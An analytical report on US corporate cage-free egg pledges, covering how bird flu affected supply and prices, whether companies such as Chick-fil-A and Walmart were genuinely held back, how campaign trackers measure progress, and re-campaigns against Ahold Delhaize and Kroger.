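The strain responsible, H5N1, can kill every chicken in an infected flock. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Egg Production and Retail Prices* (2025) explains that US policy is to kill the whole flock once a test confirms the virus in a single bird, and then to disinfect the site, so one infection can mean killing more than a million hens. The farmer then has to wait for replacements, which don't start laying until they are four or five months old. Breeders also can't raise millions of extra birds at short notice.

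People keep buying eggs when the price goes up, so a small drop in supply causes a large rise in price. The US had 5.3% fewer laying hens in 2024 than in 2021, and the average retail price rose by 64% after adjusting for inflation.

The table gives the losses by year. The figures come from the December 2024, September 2025 and March 2026 issues of *Egg Markets Overview*, a weekly report by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

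| Year | Hens lost | Share of caged flock lost | Share of cage-free flock lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 43.3 million | – | – |
| 2023 | 12.9 million | – | – |
| 2024 | 36.8 million | 7% | 19% |
| 2025, to 19 September | 36.3 million | 12% | 15% |
| 2026, to 27 March | 15.2 million | 8% | 2% |

The cage-free column leaves out organic hens. The 2024 row covers losses up to 20 December, including some hens that died in fires, and its percentages are those losses divided by the flock at the end of 2023.

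Retail prices rose and fell twice. A dozen eggs cost $1.93 in January 2022, $4.82 a year later and $2.04 in August 2023. The price then climbed to its March 2025 peak and had fallen to $2.25 by April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026).

These averages combine caged and cage-free eggs, but USDA also tracks the prices supermarkets advertise for each. The table gives the average advertised price per dozen in selected weeks.

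| Week | Caged | Cage-free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2023 | $1.75 | $3.50 |
| 20 December 2024 | $2.14 | $2.99 |
| Highest in 2025 | $4.28 (11 April) | $7.99 (21 February) |
| 19 September 2025 | $2.63 | $3.34 |
| 27 March 2026 | $1.28 | $1.80 |
| 17 July 2026 | $1.02 | $2.65 |

Advertised prices are a rough guide because they cover only eggs on promotion and change a lot from week to week. When eggs are very scarce, shops stop promoting them. In the week of 7 February 2025, USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* listed no advertised price for either kind.

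Bird flu may not account for the whole rise in egg prices. In June 2026, Cal-Maine, the largest US egg producer, and two other producers settled a price-fixing investigation by the Justice Department and 17 states. New York's attorney general said the three had coordinated for years to influence a daily price index, according to The Poultry Site's *Egg producers settle US price-fixing probe for $3.3M* (2026). Cal-Maine denied wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, producers caused part of the increase, but it affected every buyer, including the companies that kept their pledges.

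### The companies' case

Chick-fil-A (2016) announced that it would buy only cage-free eggs within ten years. Its *We're here to help* page now says its ability to do so by 2026 is "uncertain due to numerous industry dynamics" and the "significant impact" of bird flu. The page gives no figures, but government data support the company's argument better than this statement does.

Cage-free farms lost 19% of their hens in 2024, compared with 7% for caged farms. USDA described the cage-free losses as the "most disproportionate" of any production system. The national cage-free flock, including organic hens, grew by 18 million in 2023 but shrank by almost 4 million in 2024, the last full year before most of the deadlines.

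Companies with pledges also had to compete for the remaining cage-free eggs with shops that needed them by law. In the winter of 2023–24, California lost about 4 million cage-free hens. California shops may sell only cage-free eggs, so suppliers sent them eggs from other states, and the national advertised price reached $5.26, according to USDA's *Cage-free egg inventory recovers following avian flu outbreak* (2024). A restaurant chain in Georgia, where no such law applies, could save money by going back to eggs from caged hens. Nevada later suspended its own cage-free law for a time.

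Many restaurants and caterers use liquid egg, so they were also affected by the price of eggs for processing. In the first week of February 2025, that price rose from $3.90 to $6.40 a dozen, the highest USDA had recorded. Processors had put off buying on the open market until they had no choice.

Campaigners have sometimes answered this case with a misleading statistic. Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* (2026) repeats a claim from Tasting Table that more of the lost birds came from cages. This was true in 2025, when 59% did, but there were also about twice as many caged hens. Cage-free farms lost a larger share of their flock over the year as a whole, although by 7 February caged farms had lost 8.2% of their hens and cage-free farms 6%.

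Cage-free housing may have had little to do with the 2024 losses. About 58% of them were in seven states with cage-free laws, mostly California and Michigan, where a large share of hens already lived outside cages. In early 2026 the virus struck mainly in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Wisconsin, and 85% of the lost hens were in cages. Where the virus spread seems to explain much of the difference between the years.

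### Progress before the outbreak

The United States already had far fewer cage-free hens than the pledges required when the virus arrived. In March 2023, USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* estimated that companies would need 221.4 million non-organic cage-free hens to meet all their pledges. At the end of 2021, two months before the first cases, there were 92.9 million. Producers would have had to add 32 million a year to reach the target by the end of 2025, and the most they had ever added in a year was 23 million.

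By a rough estimate, bird flu caused at most about two-fifths of the final shortfall. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, the non-organic cage-free flock grew by an average of 16.7 million hens a year. Four more years at that rate would have brought it to about 160 million by the end of 2025, which is 62 million too few. The actual flock was 119.6 million, or 102 million too few. The difference of 40 million hens is the most that the outbreak could account for on this estimate.

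Bird flu looks more important if we assume that growth would have continued at its 2021 rate, the highest before the outbreak. If producers had kept adding 23 million hens a year, as they did in 2021, the flock would have reached 185 million, which is still 36 million short. The outbreak could then account for almost two-thirds of the actual shortfall. But that pace was unlikely to last, because producers in 2021 were preparing for laws that took effect in California and Massachusetts in January 2022.

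Both estimates assume that bird flu caused the entire slowdown, which favors the companies. In a trade survey that WATTAgNet published after the 2022 losses, 23 of 29 egg producers said the virus had not delayed their cage-free building projects. Five reported a delay of several months, and one a delay of more than a year. WATTAgNet blamed the lack of construction mainly on long-standing doubt that buyers would honor their pledges. The survey came before the heavy cage-free losses of 2024, so it may understate the later delays.

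Bird flu was already a known risk when the companies pledged. An outbreak in 2015 killed 34.2 million laying hens and pushed the average egg price from $1.96 in May to $2.97 in September, the month McDonald's pledged. Chick-fil-A pledged the following year, so its buyers had recently seen how the disease could reduce supply. Campaigners told Faunalytics that companies had years to prepare for another outbreak.

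### Companies that finished anyway

Several of Chick-fil-A's competitors finished switching to cage-free eggs while bird flu was spreading. Agri Marketing lists McDonald's and The Cheesecake Factory among the companies that had switched by the end of 2023. Tasting Table reports that Starbucks had done so by 2024, and that Starbucks and McDonald's have far more egg on their menus than Chick-fil-A. Campbell's finished in 2025, when egg prices were highest.

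McDonald's is a good but imperfect comparison, because it had been working on its supply since 2015 and finished before the worst year for cage-free farms. A company that started looking for eggs in 2024 would have had a much harder time, though the delay would have been its own fault.

Contracts probably explain why the price spike did less harm to companies that had started early. USDA's monthly average price for cartoned cage-free eggs sold under contract was $1.70 a dozen in November 2024 and $1.73 in both August 2025 and June 2026. Over the same period, the open-market price of loose cage-free eggs fell from several dollars a dozen to about 31 cents. Buyers with contracts therefore paid far less than the market price in late 2024 and far more in 2026.

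None of those three months falls in the worst part of early 2025. And a supplier that has just had to kill its hens can't deliver eggs even under contract, though a large buyer can spread its orders across several farms. Still, a company with long-term contracts would have had much less reason to worry about price.

### What egg producers expected

Campaigners often cite a survey of 37 US egg producers about the cage-free market in 2025 and 2026. According to Faunalytics, 49% expected ample supply, 46% expected brief shortages, and none expected lasting shortages. The other two producers may have expected a shortage of several months. WATTAgNet offered that option in what appears to be an earlier round of the survey, and one of 31 producers chose it.

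The respondents sell eggs, so they knew the market but also had a reason to reassure customers. Some were too optimistic. The average retail price stayed above $4 from December 2024 to May 2025 and shops rationed eggs, so supply was hardly ample.

A bigger limitation is that producers were comparing supply with the demand they expected, not the demand companies had promised. In the earlier round, producers predicted on average that 46.2% of American hens would be cage-free in 2025, and the share at the end of that year was 45.8%. But USDA had estimated that meeting the pledges and state laws would require about two-thirds of hens to be cage-free. Producers could expect enough eggs for everyone because they did not expect every company to buy what it had pledged.

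The survey therefore suggests that any one company could have found the eggs to meet its pledge in 2025 if it had placed firm orders in time, but it doesn't show that all of them could have. This casts doubt on a single restaurant chain's explanation, though not on the claim that the whole industry would have run short.

### After prices fell

By the summer of 2026, sellers had more cage-free eggs than they could easily sell. Videnova (2026), in *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn*, reported a record 150.7 million cage-free hens in August, including organic hens. Some producers were packing cage-free eggs as ordinary eggs to recover a little of their value. The forecasting firm LEAP Market Analytics, cited by Videnova, increasingly believed that farmers had built too much cage-free housing in response to pledges and state laws.

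Yet the non-organic flock in June was still about 94 million hens short of what USDA said the pledges required. If companies had been buying what they promised, producers would have had no surplus. Farmers had faced the same problem in 2017.

Chick-fil-A did not visibly change its approach. It declined to comment when Fox News asked about its pledge in April 2026, and it has not published the share of its eggs that are cage-free. In June it still blamed the effects of bird flu "over the past several months" on its website, although cage-free farms had lost only 2% of their hens in the first three months of the year. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Declining Egg Prices Squeeze Farmers* (2026) reported fewer than 10,000 affected birds in May.

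A national chain cannot switch thousands of restaurants to cage-free eggs because of one summer of low prices. The Farm Bureau also warned that prices this low could drive farms out of business, so the surplus may not last. But Chick-fil-A could have announced a new date, or at least a cage-free percentage. The Humane League accepts that the outbreak was a real setback and asks companies to do this.

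### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

Suppose two companies pledge to be cage-free by 2025 and both reach only 50%. The first was at 80% in 2021, before its suppliers lost their flocks. The second was at 20% and adding a few points a year. Bird flu set the first company back, and it should recover as its suppliers restock. The second was already behind and would have missed its deadline without bird flu, even though it gives bird flu as the reason. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs each company's cage-free share before February 2022 and in each year since.

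Bird flu cannot explain why some companies missed their deadlines, because those deadlines passed before the outbreak began. Burger King had promised to finish by 2017 and Wendy's by 2020, and The Humane League still listed both as behind their competitors in May 2024. The outbreak may have delayed them further.

Most of Walmart's shortfall also seems to predate the bird flu outbreak. Its cage-free share was below 30% in 2019 and is just above 30% now, while the national flock went from 23% to almost 46% cage-free. Farmers expanded cage-free production during the outbreak, so bird flu cannot explain why Walmart made so little progress.

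Chick-fil-A's case is harder to judge because it has never published a figure from before the outbreak. If 70% of its eggs were cage-free in 2021, its explanation would be reasonable. But it would have had good reason to publish such a figure, and its competitors' success and its own silence in 2026 both suggest that it was already behind when the outbreak began.

Arby's and Aramark have a stronger case that they faced a real obstacle. Both had reported success before the outbreak, Aramark with its US shell eggs, and both reported setbacks later, as one would expect if the virus was the cause. Aramark's results for 2026, a year of cheap and plentiful cage-free eggs, should make it clearer how much of its drop to 54% was due to bird flu.

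## Tracking and public reporting

Companies report the yearly figures that could show whether bird flu held them back, and campaign groups collect these figures in four main trackers. The Humane League publishes one tracker and founded the coalition that runs two of the others.

| Tracker | Run by | What it covers | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken Watch | Open Wing Alliance | Individual egg and broiler pledges worldwide | Not reporting, reporting, fulfilled |
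| EggTrack | Compassion in World Farming | Cage-free percentages at large food companies | Percentages, with a badge for 100% |
| Eggsposé | The Humane League | US companies, by sector | Fulfilled, reporting progress, not reporting, no policy |
| Fair and Fowl | Open Wing Alliance | Companies with worldwide pledges | "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs" |

### How the trackers work

The public spreadsheet behind Chicken Watch has a row for each pledge, listing its wording, deadline, country and status, and whether campaigners won it through a campaign or through dialogue. Users send in updates through an online form. Most rows link to a stored file as well as to the company's website, so a record can survive if the company deletes its page.

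Some pledges appear twice in the spreadsheet. The French retail group Les Mousquetaires has one row for Intermarché and another for Netto, but both rows contain the same broiler pledge and list both brands. The row for St Marche, a Brazilian grocer, gives both its deadline, 2028, and the year it finished, 2024. With both dates for every pledge, anyone could calculate how many companies finished on time, which the Alliance's yearly reports don't show.

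For EggTrack, Compassion in World Farming picks companies by size, egg use, market influence and deadline, and asks them to publish their figures by 31 July. It asks for separate percentages for shell eggs and egg products, by volume and region (Compassion in World Farming, *EggTrack 2022 Report*, 2022). It accepts only public figures no more than two years old, and marks companies that answer privately as "not reporting".

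EggTrack gives credit for partial progress, but its averages leave out companies that publish nothing. In 2022, about 75% of companies reported, and their average was 79% cage-free. The average for all companies would have been 60% if those that didn't report had bought no cage-free eggs, and 84% if they had bought only cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy cautiously counts companies that don't report as 0% in its own comparison of retailers.

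The Humane League tries to contact companies several months before it publishes an Eggsposé. Many do not reply, according to Faunalytics' *2025 Cage-Free Deadline Looms For U.S. Restaurants*, and the ratings rely on what the companies have made public. Sustainable Food Business reported that the 2026 edition for manufacturers had a "Hall of Fame" and a "Hall of Shame".

Fair and Fowl has the loosest criteria. Footprint's *Food businesses crack cage-free challenge* explains that a company can qualify as an Early Bird if it has fulfilled its pledge, reports progress by region or shows clear steps toward fulfilling it in emerging markets. The Alliance chose Compass Group as its leading food-service company in 2025. In 2026, Compass reported that only 58% of its US shell eggs were cage-free, so the Alliance seems to reward openness at least as much as results.

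### Who checks a company's claim

According to Faunalytics, campaign groups confirm that a company has fulfilled its pledge by reading its public statements, asking a supplier or relying on an outside audit. A supplier can confirm only its own deliveries. An auditor can compare all of a company's purchase records with its claim, but neither Chicken Watch's definition of "fulfilled" nor EggTrack's published rules require an audit for eggs. The Better Chicken Commitment, which covers broilers, does require an audit. Nine of the 12 US companies that had reported on their broiler pledges by January 2022 told Compassion that an outside auditor had checked their reports.

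Two trackers can also report the same result without independent evidence for it. The Chicken Watch spreadsheet links to an EggTrack report as evidence that McDonald's has fulfilled its pledge in France. Compassion takes its EggTrack figures from what companies publish, so both entries probably come from the same statement by McDonald's.

The demand for exact public figures is reasonable because companies can choose their words carefully. *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?* (Šimčikas, Rethink Priorities, 2019) describes two companies that gave Compassion no figures but answered Bloomberg reporters. Disney told them it already used cage-free eggs in its parks, resorts and cruise line. Hilton listed four hotel brands that were fully cage-free in the US, but left out Hilton Hotels & Resorts, which its pledge also covered. Šimčikas suggests both may have avoided Compassion's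 question because it asked for a percentage for the entire supply chain.

### How many companies report

The first edition of Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack* (2017) found that 20 of 73 US companies (27%) had published their progress, a rate Compassion called "impressive". A year later, 27 companies were reporting, but the rate was still 27% because Compassion had added more companies to the list.

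| Edition | US or North American pledges | European pledges | Worldwide pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 27% of 73 companies | – | – |
| 2018 | 27% of 100 companies | 75% of 83 companies | – |
| 2021 | 61% | 84% | 55% of 47 companies |
| 2022 | 67% of 118 companies | 85% of 128 companies | 59% of 58 companies |
| 2023 | 74% of 147 pledges | 75% of 440 pledges | 56% of 88 pledges |

Across all regions, Compassion in World Farming's *Latest EggTrack highlights cage-free progress* (2021) put the reporting rate at 71%, up from 63% in 2020. The 2023 figures, from Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack* (2024), count pledges instead of companies and cover far more of them, which may explain the fall in Europe's reporting rate. The most recent comparable figure comes from the 2026 Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare, in which 71% of large companies disclosed some progress on eggs.

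These rates count a company as reporting even if it reports on only part of its eggs. Compassion in World Farming (2018) found that 75% of the European companies had reported something, but only 43% had reported on everything their pledges covered.

Companies also tend to report late. Compassion in World Farming (2019) found that reporting increased as deadlines approached, and that companies had reported on 26% of the pledges due in 2025. McDonald's told Bloomberg around that time that it had nothing new to report beyond its 2025 deadline. Campaigners most need the figures early, while there is still time to build barns, although a company in the second year of a ten-year pledge may understandably have little to announce.

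Reporting on broilers started much lower, at 5% of US companies with pledges in January 2022. In Europe, Compassion in World Farming's *ChickenTrack 2023* (2023) lists 55 of 85 companies (65%) as reporting, and the 2025 edition puts the share at 71%. But Compassion selects the most influential companies to track. Worldwide, the reporting rate for pledges due by 2025 was only 24% in February 2026.

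### Does reporting make companies comply?

Campaigners expect reporting to improve compliance in several ways. If a company reports five years before its deadline that it is 10% of the way to meeting its pledge, campaigners can press it while it still has time to sign contracts. Reporting also gives the company's purchasing staff a figure to improve each year and to cite when they ask for a bigger budget. A manager at Danone wrote in EggTrack's 2022 edition that reporting helped the company hold itself accountable internally as well as publicly. Customers and investors can also use the reports to compare companies. FAIRR, an investor network, wrote in a foreword to the first EggTrack that transparent reporting is a good indicator of how well a company is managed.

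Chicken Watch counts a cage-free pledge as fulfilled only once the company has announced it, so reporting and fulfillment go together partly by definition. Showing that companies that report keep more of their pledges would therefore prove little.

Companies that are doing well also have more reason to report. Most of the 12 US companies that reported early on broilers had already nearly met the rules on space and surroundings. If they reported only after making that progress, reporting can't have caused it.

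The first EggTrack lists the companies that had published nothing by July 2017, which allows a rough test of whether early reporting predicted fulfilment. McDonald's, Starbucks and The Cheesecake Factory were on the list, and all three later fulfilled their pledges. BJ's Wholesale was also on it and has mostly fulfilled its pledge. Kroger and Publix published figures in 2017 but were far behind in 2026. Dunkin' reported that 10% of the eggs on its breakfast sandwiches were cage-free, and five years later it had reached only about 30%.

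Other companies fit the campaigners' theory better. Trader Joe's reported early and mostly kept its pledge, while Walmart and Albertsons reported nothing in 2017 and did not keep theirs. Early reporting was neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a pledge, though it may have helped some companies.

The overall trend doesn't settle the question either. Between 2018 and 2023, the reporting rate for American pledges rose from 27% to 74%. Yet Compassion's next full EggTrack, published in 2026, found that companies had fulfilled only 48% of 415 pledges with a 2025 deadline, according to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. (This is higher than Chicken Watch's rough estimate, perhaps because Compassion selects influential companies and counted later.) More reporting did not prevent widespread failure, but the result might have been worse without it.

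Following the same companies before and after they entered a tracker would provide better evidence. Compassion expanded EggTrack from 73 companies in 2017 to 602 businesses in the 2026 edition, so a researcher could compare companies added early with similar ones added years later. If tracking works, the first group's cage-free share should have begun to rise faster soon after Compassion added it. The comparison would require purchase records for both groups, including the years before they reported anything, and probably the companies' cooperation.

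EggTrack's older averages can't replace those records. In 2022 Compassion reported that the cage-free share of companies' European supply chains had fallen by 1.7 percentage points. This figure is the difference between the 2021 and 2022 averages, which covered partly different groups of companies. A few new companies with low figures could have lowered the average even if no company had bought more caged eggs. The 2023 edition is more useful because it also compares only the companies that were in both years' editions. Those with worldwide pledges improved by an average of 6.9%.

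An experiment would show more clearly whether pressing companies to report their progress makes them more likely to keep their pledges. The Open Wing Alliance could take 400 small companies with later deadlines, press a random half for yearly figures and leave the others alone. At the deadline, auditors would check all 400, including those that had never reported. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second had kept their pledges, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment would not isolate the effect of reporting itself, but campaigners can control only the pressure to report.

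### Companies that delete their pledges

A company that is far behind on its pledge can also respond to a tracker by disclosing less. Suppose 10% of its eggs are cage-free a year before the deadline. If it publishes that figure, campaigners and journalists can use it to show that the company is failing. If it instead removes its pledge and stays silent, it may still appear on a list of laggards, but outsiders can't tell how far behind it is.

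Trackers can encourage or discourage companies from reporting their progress. In 2025 the Alliance named Radisson the worst hotel company in *Fair and Fowl*. The Alliance's reasons, quoted in Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*, were that Radisson was reporting low levels of cage-free eggs and had removed its deadline. A company that sees this may conclude that it gains little by publishing a low figure. Compassion's 2024 review of Europe gave companies a better reason to report honestly, because it classed those likely to miss the deadline as "At Risk" and kept "Laggards" for those that did not report or had gone backwards.

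Companies changed their pledges quietly from the start. The first EggTrack notes that Delaware North, a caterer, had moved its deadline from 2016 to 2020 and dropped liquid eggs. In 2022 Compassion counted nine companies that had removed their policies. Footprint reported that by the 2026 edition, companies had withdrawn 50 pledges, removed the deadlines from another 29, and postponed 61 more. They had published revised timelines for only 21 of the postponed pledges. Compassion appears to have kept all these pledges in its total of 852, so companies could not improve the overall results by withdrawing.

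The 2024 Eggsposé listed 43 American restaurant chains that had made pledges but reported no progress, and 28 of them had removed their policies. Seven of the 28 belonged to GoTo Foods, the owner of Cinnabon and Auntie Anne's, which dropped its policy after a rebrand. Counting chains can therefore make one owner's decision look like a trend.

In September 2026, as part of its Fair and Fowl campaign, The Humane League accused six brands of abandoning their pledges: Unilever, Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, the airline caterer LSG Group and the bakery chain Le Pain Quotidien. The campaign page does not specify which brands removed their deadlines and which stopped publishing their progress. Compassion had listed Norwegian's worldwide pledge as new in 2023.

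Silence in 2017 was not a reliable warning sign of retreat. Norwegian and Wyndham were both among the silent companies that year, but so was McDonald's. It is also unclear whether tracking drove any of the six to retreat. Companies that are far behind are more likely both to attract criticism and to drop their pledges, so the two would likely occur together even if the criticism had no effect.

### The trackers' own interests

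The groups that run the trackers also campaign for the pledges and use the results to raise money. A high success rate helps them persuade donors that campaigns work and convince undecided companies that their competitors have already acted. They also need a few well-known brands to criticize. Chicken Watch records the day a company made its pledge as the "victory date", years before the deadline for going cage-free.

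These interests affect how the groups present their findings. In October 2025, The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) carried the subheading "Majority Of Global Companies Reach 2025 Cage-Free Goals". The Alliance had judged that 82% of companies with worldwide pledges were making good progress, which is a much weaker claim. The 2026 campaign page describes its six brands as laggards in an industry that is "moving on without them", but Compassion's count of 50 withdrawn pledges suggests that many other companies are behind too.

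But the same groups publish much of the evidence against their own headline claims. Compassion reported the 48% result and the withdrawals, and the Alliance makes the spreadsheet behind Chicken Watch public. Critics of the 92% fulfillment rate could base most of their case on the Alliance's data.

The pledges that trackers mark as fulfilled deserve the most suspicion, because hardly anyone has a reason to check them again. Fulfilled status gives the company good publicity, the campaigners a success and the funder a better return on its grants. A false claim by a large brand would make a good news story, but finding one takes time and money.

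Šimčikas suggested in 2019 that campaigners could offer companies free audits, perhaps through a new organization. Auditors could check a random sample instead of visiting every company. If they checked 100 pledges reported as fulfilled and found five false claims, the true share of false claims would probably be between 2% and 11%.

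## Campaigning again against companies that missed the deadline

A company that misses its deadline may face a re-campaign, a new pressure campaign to make it keep its pledge. In 2025 and 2026, animal-welfare groups ran two large re-campaigns against American grocers. The one against Ahold Delhaize ended after about a year with a new agreement, and the one against Kroger was still going in November 2026.

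### The steps of a re-campaign

Like a first campaign, a repeat campaign normally starts in private. The group asks the company why it is behind and may offer practical help. Humane World for Animals meets suppliers willing to convert, arranges visits to cage-free farms and advises companies on their plans, according to Amundson and Block (2026). Such help is more useful to a company that can't find enough cage-free eggs than to one that has decided its customers won't pay for them.

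The group also asks for a new plan with dates, since the company can no longer meet the old deadline. In *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*, Cervini (2026) asks supporters of the campaign group Animal Equality to email Kroger's leaders and demand "a clear, time-bound plan" to eliminate cages.

If the company refuses, the group criticises it publicly, which is cheap enough to do to many companies at once. Protests cost much more, as do undercover investigations of the company's suppliers. Groups often take different steps at the same time, so one may still be talking to a company while another protests outside.

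Groups that own shares can also put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. In late 2009 the Humane Society filed one at Walmart, asking how the company planned to move to cage-free eggs. It withdrew the proposal after Walmart confirmed that its Great Value eggs were cage-free, Fortune reported. A proposal can therefore help a group in negotiations even if it would lose the vote. It probably would lose, judging by an early proposal on caged eggs at Kroger that won less than 5% of the votes, according to Progressive Grocer's *Kroger Shareholders Shoot Down Proposals about Global Warming, Exec Pay*. Kroger's 2026 ballot, listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Kroger Co* (2026), had no proposal on eggs.

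Campaigners put some of their pressure on Kroger through other companies. Kroger's leaders sit on the boards of companies such as Dell and Scotiabank, and campaigners want those companies to remove them from their boards, according to *Kroger chose cages. Now it's facing a global reckoning* (McInnis, 2026). These companies have no say over Kroger's eggs, but Animal Equality UK uses a Kroger director's seat at PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, to give British supporters a local target.

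### Ahold Delhaize's changing deadlines

Ahold Delhaize is a Dutch-Belgian company with more than 2,000 American stores, including Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant and Hannaford. Its first pledges came from two companies that merged in July 2016. In February of that year, Ahold USA (2016) promised that its own-label shell eggs, about 80% of the eggs it sold, would be cage-free by 2022, "subject to available supply". A month later, Delhaize America promised to be 100% cage-free by 2025, according to The Humane League.

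After talks with the Humane Society, the merged company later promised to sell only cage-free eggs in all its stores "by 2025 or sooner" (Humane World for Animals' *Parent company of Giant Food, Food Lion and Stop & Shop*). Sources disagree on whether it made this promise in 2019 or 2020. The company missed both the 2022 and 2025 deadlines, according to Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure*.

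On 2 December 2024, Ahold Delhaize USA (2024) announced that it would miss its target because of supply, affordability and customer demand. Its new target was to make 70% of its shell-egg sales cage-free by the end of 2030 and 100% by the end of 2032. It also promised to report progress every year and to test signs pointing shoppers to cage-free eggs.

Many of the largest American animal-welfare groups spent the next year campaigning against the company. Vox described protests at its headquarters outside Amsterdam and Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where it has many stores. Sustainable Food Business counted hundreds of protests and nearly a dozen undercover investigations. *Campaign ends as Ahold Delhaize agrees to improving standards for animals* (McInnis, 2026) lists actions in 18 cities, from Dallas to São Paulo. In November 2025, Mercy For Animals and a Maine state legislator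 took a petition signed by more than 6,000 consumers to Hannaford's headquarters (Greene, 2026, *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition*).

The campaign ended on 3 March 2026. Ahold Delhaize left its 2032 deadline unchanged but agreed to publish benchmarks for every second year, report annually and put shelf labels on cage-free eggs in all its American stores.

### What the benchmarks count

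Ahold Delhaize USA's best-known benchmarks are for 75% of its egg products to be cage-free in 2026, 85% in 2028, 90% in 2030 and 100% in 2032. These count products on the shelf, so a dozen large eggs and a box of 18 from the same brand would be two products, however many of each the store sells. The company has separate, lower targets for the cage-free share of the eggs it sells. The table gives both sets, from the company's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026).

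| Year | Cut in caged products since 2025 | Cage-free share of egg products | Cage-free share of egg sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (actual) | – | 65% | 29% |
| 2026 | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| 2028 | 60% | 85% | 56% |
| 2030 | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the company agreed to the first benchmark, it was ten percentage points short on products and six short on sales, but its sales figure reached 31% in January 2026.

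The company plans to sell almost two caged cartons for every cage-free one in 2026. Amundson and Block reported its "75% cage-free goal for 2026" without explaining that the goal refers to products, so a reader could easily think that three-quarters of the company's eggs would soon be cage-free.

In 2025, caged eggs were 35% of the products but 71% of sales, so the average caged product sold about 4.5 times as much as the average cage-free one. This makes the product target fairly easy to meet. Suppose a store has 65 cage-free products and 35 caged ones. If it drops 11 caged products and adds seven cage-free ones, it has 72 cage-free and 24 caged, which is exactly 75% cage-free. But if the 11 were slow sellers, customers might keep buying almost as many caged eggs as before.

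The sales targets are harder, and they rise fastest in the last two years. The cage-free share of egg sales rose four percentage points in 2025. To stay on schedule, it must rise six points in 2026, about ten a year in 2027 and 2028, seven a year in 2029 and 2030, and 15 a year in 2031 and 2032. By then, the shoppers still buying caged eggs will probably be those who care most about price.

The company is also only "aiming" to meet the targets, and the final step depends on the rules of WIC, a federal programme that helps low-income mothers and young children buy certain foods. WIC does not cover cage-free eggs in some states, so shops there may need to keep selling eggs from caged hens to these customers.

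### Was the agreement a victory?

Josh Balk, whose Accountability Board took part in the campaign, told Vox that the new policy was a "night and day" improvement and the strongest of any conventional American grocer. The campaigners argue mainly that they can now check whether the company is on schedule. If cage-free eggs make up only 31% of sales at the end of 2026, the groups can object six years before the final deadline. They also hoped the result would persuade other grocers to publish plans. Vox described the campaign as a test of whether corporate pressure still worked.

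The agreement may not count as a victory, because Ahold Delhaize had already announced much of what it agreed to. A company spokesperson told Vox that the agreement gave "more detail about our previously announced plans". The company had announced the 70% target for 2030, the annual reports and the signs in December 2024. It had committed to regular updates then, although Vox reported that it hadn't, and it published one in August 2025. By then more than 65% of its egg products were cage-free and three of its five chains had put up the signs, according to Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2025).

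The main gains from a year of campaigning were the 2026 and 2028 milestones, the targets for removing caged products and more prominent labels. The campaign may also have made the company less likely to abandon its 2032 deadline, which is harder to measure but could matter more. But the policy will come seven years late for the 5 to 7 million hens that Animal Equality estimates it will affect.

The milestones will help only if campaigners act when the company misses one. Ahold Delhaize missed an earlier milestone, the 2022 deadline for own-label eggs, and the large campaign began only after it had also postponed the next deadline. The first test of the new milestones should come around March 2027, if the company publishes its 2026 results at the same time of year as its last annual update.

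Target announced a new plan within weeks of the agreement. On its *Animal Welfare* page, it commits to selling only cage-free eggs by 2030, five years after its original deadline. More than half the eggs it sells are already cage-free, and it expects to reach between 57% and 61% by the end of 2026. The ranges for later years are wider, such as 71% to 84% in 2028, so Target could meet that milestone with only 71%. Like Ahold Delhaize's plan, Target's depends on WIC rules, and it also makes an exception for major disruptions such as bird flu.

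It is unclear how much the Ahold Delhaize campaign influenced Target. Campaigners had named Target as one of the next companies that should act, and on 23 March Amundson and Block were still asking readers to sign a petition against it. Target says it acted because the egg supply had recovered. It also had less left to do than most grocers. But if Target acted partly to avoid a similar campaign, the groups gained more that year than just the Ahold Delhaize agreement.

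### Kroger's retreat

Kroger made its pledge in March 2016, after an animal-welfare group put up billboards near its Cincinnati headquarters, according to The Daily Meal's *Kroger Supermarket Chain Will Switch to 100 Percent Cage-Free Eggs by 2025*. It has since changed its target and its reasons. The 2016 wording in the table comes from Consumerist's *Another Day, Another Company Switching To Cage-Free Eggs* (2016), and the rest comes from Kroger's *Animal Welfare Policy* (2022), *Laying Hen Welfare Update* (2022) and *Laying Hen Welfare* statement (2026).

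| Date | Target | Reasons Kroger gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | "Goal" of 100% by 2025 | Customers were moving to cage-free eggs |
| August 2022 | About 70% of eggs sold by 2030 | Suppliers were converting slowly; customers wanted affordable eggs |
| November 2022 | The same; to decide later if 100% is "feasible" | Cage-free supply exceeded demand; the pandemic and the economy |
| May 2026 | 70% by 2030 | Affordability; bird flu |

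Kroger's two explanations from 2022 are hard to reconcile. If there were already more cage-free eggs than its customers wanted, slow conversion by suppliers could hardly have held it back. Affordability is the more consistent reason. Kroger says its cage-free eggs cost about 30% more to produce and argues that a faster change would hurt its poorest customers most. It did plan to spend an additional $45 million on supply agreements, prices and promotions to reach 70%.

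Mercy For Animals criticised Kroger's retreat from its 100% cage-free commitment in January 2023 (Bugga, *Kroger Backtracks on Commitment to Going 100 Percent Cage-Free*). Two months later, Michigan's attorney general wrote to Kroger about a report that its shoppers were buying caged eggs believing they were cage-free (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Kroger Caged Chicken Eggs*, 2023). The letter asked for clear signs in its stores, according to CityBeat (2026). Neither intervention brought back the 100% target, and the 2025 deadline passed.

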